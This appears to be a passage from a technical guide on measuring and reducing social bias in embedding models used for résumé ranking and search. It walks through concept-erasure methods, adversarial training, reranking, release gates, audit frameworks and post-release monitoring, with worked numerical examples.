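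How many directions matter can be seen in image-text models. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate*, applied INLP to CLIP's vectors for photographs of faces. An earlier method had overwritten the 100 numbers, out of 512, that best predicted gender, and it lowered a linear probe's accuracy by less than one percentage point. Removing directions worked better, but removing many of them also affected other attributes. These are the probe's accuracies:

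| Removed | Gender | Race | Age group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 94.7% | 71.4% | 60.2% |
| 5 gender directions | 67.7% | 71.5% | 60.1% |
| 10 gender directions | 59.3% | 71.5% | 59.8% |
| 10 race directions | 68.3% | 19.1% | 47.5% |
| 10 age directions | 55.5% | 30.8% | 29.6% |
| Guessing | 50% | 14.3% | 11.1% |

Removing ten age directions hid gender better than removing ten gender directions did. An engineer who removed the age directions to hide age but keep gender, say for a medical image search, would not have noticed the loss of gender information unless she had probed for both.

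Zhao and colleagues then removed five directions and used CLIP to identify the occupations of people in photographs. In one version of CLIP, the average difference between two groups in how often the model chose an occupation fell from 11.6 to 9.9 percentage points, and accuracy fell from 52.2% to 51.3%. For image search, they measured how far the groups' shares of the top 100 results differed from their shares of the collection. This measure fell from 0.17 to 0.07, though it varied a good deal between runs. The method made results somewhat fairer with little loss of accuracy, but the occupation gap shrank far less than one might expect from the fall in probe accuracy.

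### Least-squares concept erasure

INLP has no natural stopping point and may remove more than it needs to. Least-squares concept erasure (LEACE), which Nora Belrose and colleagues introduced in 2023, calculates the smallest sufficient change in one step. The formula is

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

Here μ is the average of all the vectors. W rescales them so that they vary equally in every direction, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. P keeps only the directions in which the rescaled vectors vary with the group. For two groups, the formula simplifies to

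r(x) = x − δ × [δᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ)] / [δᵀΣ⁻¹δ]

where δ is the difference between the group averages and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each number varies and how the numbers vary together.

Take two women at (2, 1) and (0, 1) and two men at (−2, −1) and (0, −1). The women average (1, 1), the men average (−1, −1), and μ is (0, 0). The first number has a variance of 2, the second has a variance of 1, and their covariance is 1. Putting these values into the formula gives a simple rule, which is to subtract the second number from both numbers:

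| | Original | After mean projection | After LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| First woman | (2, 1) | (0.5, −0.5) | (1, 0) |
| Second woman | (0, 1) | (−0.5, 0.5) | (−1, 0) |
| First man | (−2, −1) | (−0.5, 0.5) | (−1, 0) |
| Second man | (0, −1) | (0.5, −0.5) | (1, 0) |

Both methods make the groups' averages equal, but LEACE moves the vectors by an average squared distance of 2, compared with 2.5 for mean projection. LEACE also keeps the two women's vectors at their original distance of 2, while mean projection leaves them 1.41 apart. If the difference between them reflected their qualifications, LEACE would have preserved it.

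After LEACE, no linear classifier can achieve a lower average loss than one that ignores the vector and gives everyone the same prediction. This holds for logistic regression and any other linear classifier with a convex loss, meaning one whose graph never bends downwards. LEACE gives both groups the same average vector, so any linear score also has the same average in both groups. With a convex loss, replacing every score with that average never increases the average loss. Among all linear changes (with a constant shift allowed) that achieve this guarantee, LEACE moves the vectors the least in mean squared distance.

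The guarantee covers the loss, not accuracy. Suppose four women score −3, 1, 1 and 1, and four men score 3, −1, −1 and −1. Both groups average 0, yet someone who guessed "woman" for every positive score and "man" for every negative one would be right 75% of the time. The guarantee is exact only for the applicants whose vectors were used in the calculation. For new applicants it holds approximately, and less well if the firm had few résumés to learn from.

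A dot product with an advert is a linear score, so after LEACE, men's and women's résumés have the same average dot product with any advert. Cosine similarity also divides by the length of the résumé's vector, which can bring back a small difference. Equal averages also don't ensure equal selection rates. If men's scores are more spread out, more men will reach both the top 40 and the bottom 40.

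### Which classifiers each method stops

Gonen and Goldberg used a non-linear classifier, so none of the linear methods fully addresses their result. In the earlier example, with women at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and men at (1, −1) and (−1, 1), the two groups already have the same average. LEACE therefore changes nothing, and a small neural network can still separate the groups.

*Shielded Representations* (2023) replaces INLP's linear classifier with a neural network. Each vector moves in the direction that changes the network's prediction fastest, far enough to make the network undecided if its output were linear:

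x′ = x − f(x)∇f / |∇f|²

Here f(x) is the network's log-odds that the person belongs to the group, and ∇f is its gradient at x. If f is linear, this step is the INLP projection. If it isn't, each vector moves in its own direction, and the method has to repeat the step with new networks. In the example with four points, suppose the network uses the product of the two numbers. One step moves (1, 1) to (0.5, 0.5) and (1, −1) to (0.5, −0.5), and a new network could still separate the groups perfectly.

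Mogharabin, Kaplan and colleagues (2026), in *KINDER*, took a different route. Their method passes each vector through many random cosine functions, which produces a longer vector whose averages also reflect non-linear patterns. It then removes the directions in which the groups' averages differ. Mogharabin and colleagues also compare what earlier methods guarantee:

| Method | Source of the removed directions | Classifiers it guards against |
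|---|---|---|
| INLP | Repeated linear classifiers | Linear |
| LEACE | Covariance between vectors and groups | Linear |
| QLEACE, an extension of LEACE | Closed formula | Quadratic |
| Kernel concept erasure | A contest with a non-linear classifier | Those in one chosen family |
| KINDER | Group averages of the longer vectors | All, but only under further assumptions |

KINDER makes the groups equal in the averages it measures. This implies full independence only under the assumptions in the last row, that these averages capture every difference between the groups or that the data follow a particular model. An auditor can't verify either assumption from a sample, so she should still train new probes of several kinds on the result.

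The practical gains are mixed. On the biographies from "Bias in Bios", the largest gap between men's and women's recognition rates in any occupation was 47 points with an unmodified BERT, 45 after LEACE and 41.5 after KINDER. A measure of the typical gap fell from 16.2 to 14.5 with LEACE and to 15.2 with KINDER. Neither method comes close to closing the gaps, which also depend on what the classifier learns from its training labels. The study didn't test rankings by cosine similarity, so the firm can't assume that KINDER's results would carry over.

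### Training against an adversary

Instead of editing finished vectors, a developer can train a network to produce new ones from which gender is hard to predict. The network has three parts. An encoder turns the input into a new vector, one output predicts the applicant's suitability, and a second output, the adversary, tries to predict gender. The training loss is

loss = score loss + λ × gender loss

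A gradient reversal layer between the encoder and the adversary passes vectors forward unchanged but flips the sign of the gradients sent back to the encoder. As the adversary learns to predict gender from the vectors, the encoder therefore learns to produce vectors that make gender harder to predict.

Suppose one of the encoder's weights would have to fall by 0.03 to improve the score prediction and by 0.05 to improve the gender prediction. With λ = 0.4, the weight would fall by 0.03 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.05 without reversal and by 0.03 − 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.01 with it. With reversal and λ = 1, the weight would rise by 0.02, making the score prediction somewhat less accurate and gender harder to predict.

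Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys tried this with all nine embedding models. These are the gaps, in percentage points, between the shares of qualified men and qualified women whom each system found, with averages calculated from their results:

| Biographies | Without adversary | With adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 49 to 63 (average 54) | 19 to 49 (average 31) |
| Scrubbed | 9 to 21 (average 16) | 11 to 25 (average 19) |

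The adversary narrowed the gap for all nine models on the original biographies, but on the scrubbed ones it narrowed the gap for five and widened it for four. Each person accounts for about two points, so many of these differences reflect only a handful of applicants. Scrubbing alone left a smaller gap than the adversary alone for eight of the nine models and did equally well or better on the study's other fairness measures, so the adversary is not a substitute for editing the text. Adding it to scrubbed text did help the system find more of the qualified applicants overall for eight of the nine models.

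The researchers deliberately trained the network on scores biased by gender. This rewards the network for detecting gender, and it probably makes both remedies look more effective than they would be with fairer records. The study's error measure also compares predictions with the biased scores, so a system that corrected the bias completely would look less accurate. When choosing among models, the researchers accepted up to 30% more error on the original biographies but only 10% more on the scrubbed ones.

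Adversarial training protects only against classifiers like the adversary, so after training the auditor should discard the adversary and train new probes, including stronger ones. The one study that appears to succeed against Gonen and Goldberg's tests is too small to be conclusive. *Using Adversarial Debiasing to Remove Bias from Word Embeddings* (Kenna, 2021) found that clusters matched gender for 66% of words after adversarial training, compared with 89% after projection and 99% originally. But the embedding covered only the 1,312 words that occur at least twice in Kafka's *Metamorphosis*. The adversarial version also had twice as much training, and Kenna didn't check whether its vectors still represented meaning well.

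Our firm ranks by cosine similarity and trains nothing, so it would have to add a trained layer to use this method. That layer would need labels, and the obvious source is the firm's past decisions. Training on those decisions could introduce a worse bias than the one the firm set out to remove.

### Erasing without group labels

All of these vector methods need to know which group each person in a sample belongs to, and many firms don't have this information. *Debiasing Without Protected Attributes* uses what people write about themselves instead. Its data come from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, where the task is to predict whether users found an answer helpful. Let x be the vector of a question with its answer and h the vector of the answerer's profile text. The method first averages the products of the two over all n examples:

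Ω = (1/n) Σ xhᵀ

The method then uses singular value decomposition to find the 50 directions in x that vary most closely with the profiles, and removes them. If profiles mention countries, jobs and seniority, one round can reduce several kinds of bias.

On Stack Overflow, erasure without country labels reduced a measure of unequal true positive rates between countries from 11.5 to 2.0. Erasure with labels reduced it to 3.4, and removing 50 random directions reduced it only to 10.8. Accuracy fell from 67.4% to 65.1% without labels and to 66.8% with them. The version without labels removed many more directions, which probably explains part of both its larger reduction in inequality and its larger loss of accuracy. Results were weaker elsewhere. On the site about English usage, the gap between more and less active users fell from 9.6 to 6.5 without labels and to 3.6 with them. For gender, which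 the researchers guessed from display names, the gap on Stack Overflow rose from 0.3 to 1.5.

A résumé describes its author, so treating the whole text as h would remove the directions that describe people's qualifications. The firm could instead use only the hobbies section as h, since it often reveals gender, and erase whatever varies with that section from the vector of the remaining text. Nobody seems to have tried this on résumés, and the auditor would still need a sample with known groups to check the result.

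### Overlapping groups

Erasing sex and race separately can leave information about their combinations in the vectors. Suppose one number in the vectors is 1 for Black women and white men and −1 for Black men and white women, and all four groups are the same size. That number then averages 0 for women, men, Black applicants and white applicants. LEACE therefore removes nothing from it for either attribute, although the number could still put Black men and white women at a disadvantage.

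The solution is to treat the four combinations as four groups and make all their averages equal, which requires removing up to three directions instead of two. But each group is then smaller, so its average is less certain. With ten Black women in the sample, the standard error of each number in their average vector is about a third of that number's standard deviation, so some of what the method removes may be noise. If the firm instead erases attributes one after another, it should calculate each new direction from the already cleaned vectors. Otherwise, the second removal can put back some of what the first took out.

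Mogharabin and colleagues tested combinations of groups on hospital records. The simpler methods widened the gap between the best- and worst-served combinations from 47 points to 53 with INLP and 54 with LEACE, and overall accuracy fell from 92% to about 79%. Most of that loss came from replacing the original prediction network with a linear classifier, which also lowered KINDER's accuracy to 81%. The F1 score rose slightly for both INLP and LEACE, so accuracy alone overstates the damage. When the researchers trained KINDER together with the prediction network, accuracy stayed at 92% and the gap narrowed to 45 points. In a second task on the same records, however, KINDER's error for the worst-served combination rose from 5.6 to 7.0. The method that is fairest for each attribute separately can therefore be worse for people who belong to two disadvantaged groups.

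### Information the task needs

Erasure can also remove differences that an application depends on. Suppose everyone in the firm's records is a nurse or an engineer, and 60% of the women and 10% of the men are nurses. Nurses' résumés have an average dot product of 0.8 with a nursing advert, and engineers' have 0.5. Women then average 0.68 and men 0.53, only because more of the women are nurses. LEACE makes these averages equal, so it has to shrink the difference between nurses and engineers or give male engineers a better score for nursing jobs than female engineers.

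The firm can avoid this by calculating the group averages separately within each occupation and removing only the differences that remain. This preserves the distinction between nurses and engineers, but not finer distinctions within an occupation. If male engineers specialise in bridges more often than female engineers do, the method will treat that specialism as a sign of gender and remove it, making jobs that involve bridges harder to fill. The firm can detect this only by checking whether people whom recruiters have judged to be qualified still rank well.

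Editing the text allows finer choices. "President of the Society of Women Engineers" can become "president of a professional engineering society", which hides the applicant's gender but keeps the evidence that she can run an organisation. A translator's languages may reveal her ethnicity, but they have to stay in for a translation job and could be removed for most others. The film service needs information about sexual orientation, so it can leave those mentions in.

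## Choosing a remedy, deciding on release and testing again

Deleting names and erasing directions change what goes into the ranking. The firm could also leave the text and vectors alone and change something around them, such as the embedding model, the order of the results or the product. For a bias that it judges harmful, it has seven such options:

| Option | When it fits | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
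| Accept the bias and record it | The effect is small or easy to undo | The harm continues |
| Choose another embedding model | Another model does better on the firm's own texts | The new model may have other biases |
| Change the query or add context | A request is ambiguous | The effect is hard to predict |
| Rerank results or adjust the final decision | Good candidates are present but too far down | It often needs group labels, and the law may forbid it |
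| Change the product | The system has to guess something it can't know | Users may have more to read or choose from |
| Narrow the use | The harm occurs only in some tasks, languages or kinds of text | Staff may drift back to the wider use |
| Don't deploy | No remedy works well enough, or nobody can test the system | The old process may be biased too |

Accepting a bias is different from ignoring it. Packer and colleagues point out that a developer who has tested her app and decided to do nothing at least won't be surprised when users complain. The firm should record who accepted the bias, why, and when they will review the decision.

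Changing the product is sometimes the simplest remedy, as when the messaging app offers both "he" and "she" instead of guessing the engineer's gender. The résumé ranker has no equally simple fix, because recruiters only have time for 40 résumés. The firm could instead narrow how it uses the ranker, for example by ranking full résumés but not short profiles, where a name has more influence.

Before rejecting the tool, the auditor should find out what would replace it. Recruiters who read 400 résumés by hand may favour some names too. She can give them the same matched résumés and compare their gap with the tool's.

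### Choosing another embedding model

Public leaderboards can suggest models to test. CodeSOTA's *MTEB evidence for choosing embeddings* advises developers to treat a benchmark score as a starting point, then compare the models on their own documents with everything else held fixed. The firm should therefore use the same adverts, résumés, instructions and recruiters' judgements for each model. It should also compare shortlists of the same length, because a cosine of 0.6 indicates different degrees of similarity in different models. Other people's results are a weak guide, since text-embedding-3-small did well on police reports but badly on résumés.

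Packer and colleagues also suggest using several embeddings and handling the cases where they disagree. Suppose one model ranks a woman's résumé 35th and another ranks it 52nd. If recruiters read every résumé in either model's top 40, they will see hers. If the two lists have 28 résumés in common, the recruiters have to read 40 + 40 − 28 = 52 résumés instead of 40. This doesn't help with a bias that both models share.

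### Adding context before embedding

Another idea is to add text to the input indicating what the model should ignore. Uriot (2024), in *On Debiasing Text Embeddings Through Context Injection*, tested this on 19 models. For each of 48 occupations, Uriot embedded a short text about a person with that occupation and checked whether it was closer to 20 female words or 20 male words. The score is the share of occupations whose text was closer to the words for the stereotypical gender. Uriot then added a sentence stating that the person's gender was unknown and recalculated the score.

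Without the extra sentence, the eight models that ranked highest on the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark (MTEB), a public leaderboard, had bias scores between 0.94 and 0.98. Higher-ranked models generally had more bias, with a correlation of 0.77 between ranking and score. Uriot warns that a low score doesn't mean a weak model is fair, because the model may miss subtle relationships. A firm that picks the top model on the leaderboard should therefore expect it to have learned stereotypes about occupations.

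The extra sentence lowered the score in seven of these eight models, to between 0.69 and 0.89, and left the eighth at 0.94. Uriot also reports that the sentence often overshoots and moves occupations towards the female words. Some of this overshooting comes from a change of formula. For texts with the extra sentence, the score is the larger of the share of occupations on the stereotypical side and the share nearer to the female words. Four models went from 0.38 to 1.0. Eighteen of the 48 occupations are stereotypically female, so a model that places all 48 nearer to the female words scores 18/48 = 0.38 by the original formula and 48/48 = 1 by the new one. Those four models had probably placed every occupation nearer to the female words even without the extra sentence.

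The results for wealth are harder to dismiss. One model scored 0.76 on plain texts about ethnic groups and 1.0 with the neutral context. A score of 1.0 means either that every group followed the stereotype or that every group lay nearer to the words for poverty, neither of which is neutral. For age, a few models scored close to 0.5 with the neutral context, but all except one of them had already done so on the plain texts. The firm could add a similar sentence to its résumés, but it would have to rerun the matched-input test because the sentence might make the ranking worse.

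Context works better when it makes a request more specific. Uriot proposes running an ambiguous search twice, first specifying women and then men. The second search keeps every passage that matches at least as well as the weakest result of the first. In a small example, this found all 15 relevant passages. The comparison with an ordinary list of ten is unfair, though, because a list of ten can't hold 15 passages even without bias.

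*Amazon Nova Multimodal Embeddings*, AWS's documentation for an Amazon model, also recommends that customers consider specifying people's attributes in the query. This suits a viewer who wants films about women engineers, but an employer who added "male" to a search for engineers would be discriminating.

### Reranking

Reranking changes the order of the results after the embedding has scored them. Suppose someone asks the film service for films about engineers, and three of the ten best matches have a woman in the lead. The service shows only the first five, all of which are about men. It could rerank the list in three steps:

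1. Set a target share. Here it is 30%, the share of films about women among the ten.
2. Multiply the target by each position and round down. This gives the minimum number of films about women up to that point, for example 0.3 × 4 = 1.2, or one film, by the fourth place.
3. Fill the places from the top. Take the best film left, unless that would break the minimum. In that case, take the best film about a woman.

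| Place | Original film (cosine) | Lead | Minimum so far | Reranked film |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A (0.82) | Man | 0 | A |
| 2 | B (0.81) | Man | 0 | B |
| 3 | C (0.80) | Man | 0 | C |
| 4 | D (0.79) | Man | 1 | F |
| 5 | E (0.78) | Man | 1 | D |
| 6 | F (0.77) | Woman | 1 | E |
| 7 | G (0.75) | Man | 2 | H |
| 8 | H (0.74) | Woman | 2 | G |
| 9 | I (0.70) | Man | 2 | I |
| 10 | J (0.62) | Woman | 3 | J |

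Viewers now see F instead of E, which lowers the cosine by 0.01. The rule for applying the target matters as much as the target itself. FA*IR, a method from 2017, requires more films about women only where the list has significantly fewer than the target would produce by chance. With a target of 30% and a significance level of 10%, it requires none in the first six places, so it would leave the original list unchanged.

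For a chatbot that reads several documents, the order also affects the answer. *Fairness-Aware Retrieval Optimization for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* models this as

bias of the answers = w₁E₁ + w₂E₂ + ... + b

where E₁ is the share of documents about women minus the share about men in first place, w₁ is the influence of that place, and b is mostly the language model's own bias. Suppose the weights are 0.6 and 0.3 and b is −0.1. If first place is balanced, second place needs a bias of 0.33, or two documents about women for every one about a man, to bring the answers to zero.

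The researchers estimated the weights by changing the lists and recording the answers. Their algorithm, FARO, gives each document a bonus or penalty based on its group and place. It tries 81 sizes of adjustment and keeps the most relevant lists whose predicted bias is within 0.1 of zero. The actual bias was within this limit in 17 of 24 combinations of model, topic and list length. With three documents about historical figures, Llama's gender bias fell from −0.76 to −0.08. The lists still had a relevance of 0.93, on a scale from 0 (the least relevant of 20 candidates) to 1 (the most relevant).

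FARO failed in some cases. With two documents, it moved Qwen's political bias from −0.38 to 0.14, past the limit in the opposite direction, and it hardly changed Gemma's. A score of zero can also be misleading, because refusals count as neutral. Without any documents, Mistral refused every question about gender and got a perfect score. The method handles only two groups, and it needs documents with group labels and new weights for each language model.

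Reranking people raises legal problems that reranking films mostly doesn't. Since 1991, Title VII has forbidden American employers to adjust scores or use different cut-offs on employment-related tests because of race, sex or any other characteristic it covers. If the firm added 0.01 to every woman's cosine, a court might well find that it broke this rule. Reserving ten places for women could count as intentional discrimination. The European Court of Justice has let public employers prefer a woman to an equally qualified man where women are under-represented, but only if the preference isn't automatic. The firm should take legal advice before it uses group labels in a live ranking.

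An employer can make other adjustments without knowing anyone's group. For example, if recruiters read the top 60 applications instead of the top 40, an applicant can still lose a place because of their name, but applicants near the new cut-off are probably less likely to be qualified.

### The release gate

A release gate is a point that the tool can't pass until a named person has approved a written record. The record should contain the harm statements, the limits set before testing, the results with their uncertainty, the remedy, a retest on new data, and the decision and the reasons for it.

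Suppose the firm's head of recruitment has to decide on the résumé ranker. The limits are a two-point difference in selection rates between matched résumés and a five-point difference in the rates at which qualified people reach the top 40. The auditor gets these gaps, in percentage points with 90% intervals:

| Harm | First test | Remedy | Retest | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black names lose to white names | 1.4 (0.4 to 2.4) | Delete names | 0.1 (0.0 to 0.2) | Pass |
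| Qualified people who write in dialect are missed | 18 (8 to 28) | Embed lists of jobs, skills and qualifications instead of free text | 7 (−3 to 17) | Insufficient information |
| Women's names and activities lose in engineering | 4.0 (2.5 to 5.5) | Delete names and neutralise activities | 0.6 (0.1 to 1.1) | Pass |

Nursing adverts need a matching test for men, and they pass it here too. In the dialect retest, 47% of the 300 qualified applicants who write in standard English reached the top 40, compared with 40% of the 80 who write in dialect. The remedy seems to help, but the interval around this seven-point gap includes zero and extends beyond the five-point limit in one direction. Even if the true gap were zero, the auditor would need about four times as many applicants to show that it was within five points.

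The head of recruitment should also check that the tool finds qualified applicants. In the retest, 173 of the 380 qualified applicants (46%) reached the top 40, while choosing 40 from 400 at random would have found about 10% of them. The tool is useful, so the firm has a reason to keep working on it.

The decision is not to release the software yet. For the next six months, it ranks every applicant, but nobody sees the ranking, and recruiters judge all the résumés themselves. This takes more of their time, but it gives the auditor judgements that the ranking couldn't have influenced. If the dialect gap then falls clearly within the limit, the head of recruitment can approve the tool for the adverts and languages in the test. If the gap is clearly above the limit, the firm has to find another remedy or abandon the project.

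### Published frameworks

Several published frameworks cover parts of this process. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020), by Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues, divides an internal audit into scoping, mapping, collecting documents, testing and reflection. The auditors work for the company but not for the team that built the system, and they finish before release. This framework is the closest to the gate because it begins with the system's use and possible harms and ends with a plan to reduce the risks.

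Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards in 2019. A model card is a short document that describes a model's intended uses, the data behind it, and test results for different groups and combinations of groups. It helps a buyer more than an auditor, because the developer can't know every application.

The American standards agency NIST published its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. Its four functions are govern, map, measure and manage, and the last includes deciding whether deployment should go ahead. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from the same year, sets requirements for how an organisation manages its AI systems. An outside body can certify that a firm meets them, but the certificate covers the firm's procedures and doesn't show that any particular shortlist is fair. ISO's technical report TR 24027 covers measuring and treating bias.

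None of these documents sets a numerical limit on the gap in a résumé ranking, so a firm could follow all of them and still allow a gap of 20 points. They are most useful for assigning duties and ensuring that someone keeps records.

### What embedding providers disclose

A firm that buys its embeddings may find that the provider's bias tests are not enough. In an older guide for ada-002 and earlier models, OpenAI reported results from SEAT and from Winogender, a test of gender and pronouns. It found that its models linked positive sentiment more strongly with European American names than with African American names, and linked negative stereotypes with Black women. OpenAI gave no scores, called the tests preliminary, and recommended that customers run their own.

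OpenAI's current guide, *Vector embeddings*, has no section on bias. It covers the two newer models, text-embedding-3-small and text-embedding-3-large. OpenAI's *Embeddings FAQ* still described them as its newest this summer, more than two years after their release. The lack of a bias section doesn't show that these models are less biased than ada-002.

The model card in Google DeepMind's *EmbeddingGemma* lists "perpetuation of biases" as a risk and encourages monitoring and debiasing, but it reports only performance scores. Google's technical report on Gemini Embedding 2, by Choi, Duerig and many colleagues, evaluates searches across text, images, video and sound but includes no test of social bias.

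AWS (2024) announced a "service card" for its Titan text embeddings, a document covering intended uses, limitations and design choices. In the card for the newer Nova model, AWS reports testing for stereotypes and hate with a private dataset. It also says that searches for "engineer" or "nurse" return a more balanced mix of men and women than before. The card gives no figures for either claim, so customers can't check them or compare Nova with other models. AWS tells customers who use the model for consequential decisions to assess the risks and add human oversight, testing and other safeguards.

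These documents leave it to the customer to test a particular use. That is reasonable for a ranking that only the firm can see, but providers could still publish association tests and matched-input results for common uses such as hiring. The firm should ask for them before it signs a contract.

### What forces a new audit

An approval covers one model, used in one way on one kind of applicant. The firm should test again when any of these changes:

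- **The model.** Google's *EmbeddingGemma* page now describes version 2, which has a new architecture and accepts images, video and sound as well as text. It reads up to 8,192 tokens (words or parts of words), compared with about 2,000 before, so the end of a long résumé that the old version cut off can now affect the vector. According to CodeSOTA, it scores 78.68 on MTEB's code tasks and 68.46 on its English ones. The first version scored 68.76 and 69.67, so the upgrade is much better with code and slightly worse with English.
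- **The language.** A list of English names and pronouns won't reveal a problem with German job titles.
- **The users.** If the firm starts recruiting graduates, age and university may matter more than they did for experienced engineers.
- **The cut-off.** A name that costs nobody an interview when recruiters read 100 résumés may do so when they read 40.
- **The use of stored vectors.** If the firm later trains a classifier on its résumé vectors, the classifier may use information that the ranking ignored.

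The firm may not be able to choose when the model changes. AWS's *Titan Text Embeddings V2* page, for a model launched in April 2024, guaranteed availability only until April 2025, with a legacy period of at least six months. When a provider withdraws a model, the firm must re-embed all its stored résumés, because vectors from different models aren't comparable. It should start testing a replacement well before the deadline.

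A provider may also change something without issuing a new version number. To detect this, the firm can save the vectors of a hundred texts and embed the same texts again every week. If the new vectors differ from the saved ones by more than rounding error, the firm should find out why and repeat the matched-input test.

### Monitoring without group labels

After release, the auditor would like to compare the selection rates of ethnic groups every month, but many applicants don't state their ethnicity, and in some countries employers rarely ask. Matched-input tests still work, because she supplies the names and other signals herself. She can run a small set each week on the latest adverts. These tests would miss a problem caused by something she doesn't vary, such as a new style of writing.

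The firm can also invite applicants to answer a voluntary survey, and keep the answers away from recruiters. People who fear discrimination may be less likely to answer, which would make the results incomplete, so the auditor should report the response rate along with the gap.

Some auditors guess ethnicity from names and postcodes. This can harm the people concerned, and wrong guesses tend to make gaps between groups look smaller than they are. Suppose two groups of equal size have selection rates of 10% and 20%, and the guesses are right for 80% of each group. The first group will seem to have a rate of 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 20% = 12%, and the second a rate of 18%, so the measured gap is six points instead of ten. Wrong guesses can also make a gap look larger than it is if people whose group is hard to guess fare differently from the rest.

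Recruiters can also check the ranking without dividing applicants into groups. Each month, they read 20 résumés chosen at random from the 360 below the cut-off. If three of the 20 applicants are qualified, the ranking has missed an estimated 3/20 × 360 = 54 qualified people for that advert. Because the sample is small, the true number could be anywhere from about 12 to 136, but the estimate becomes more precise as more months are sampled. The recruiters can also look for what the missed applicants have in common, such as a career break or a foreign degree, and can interview these applicants while the job is still open.
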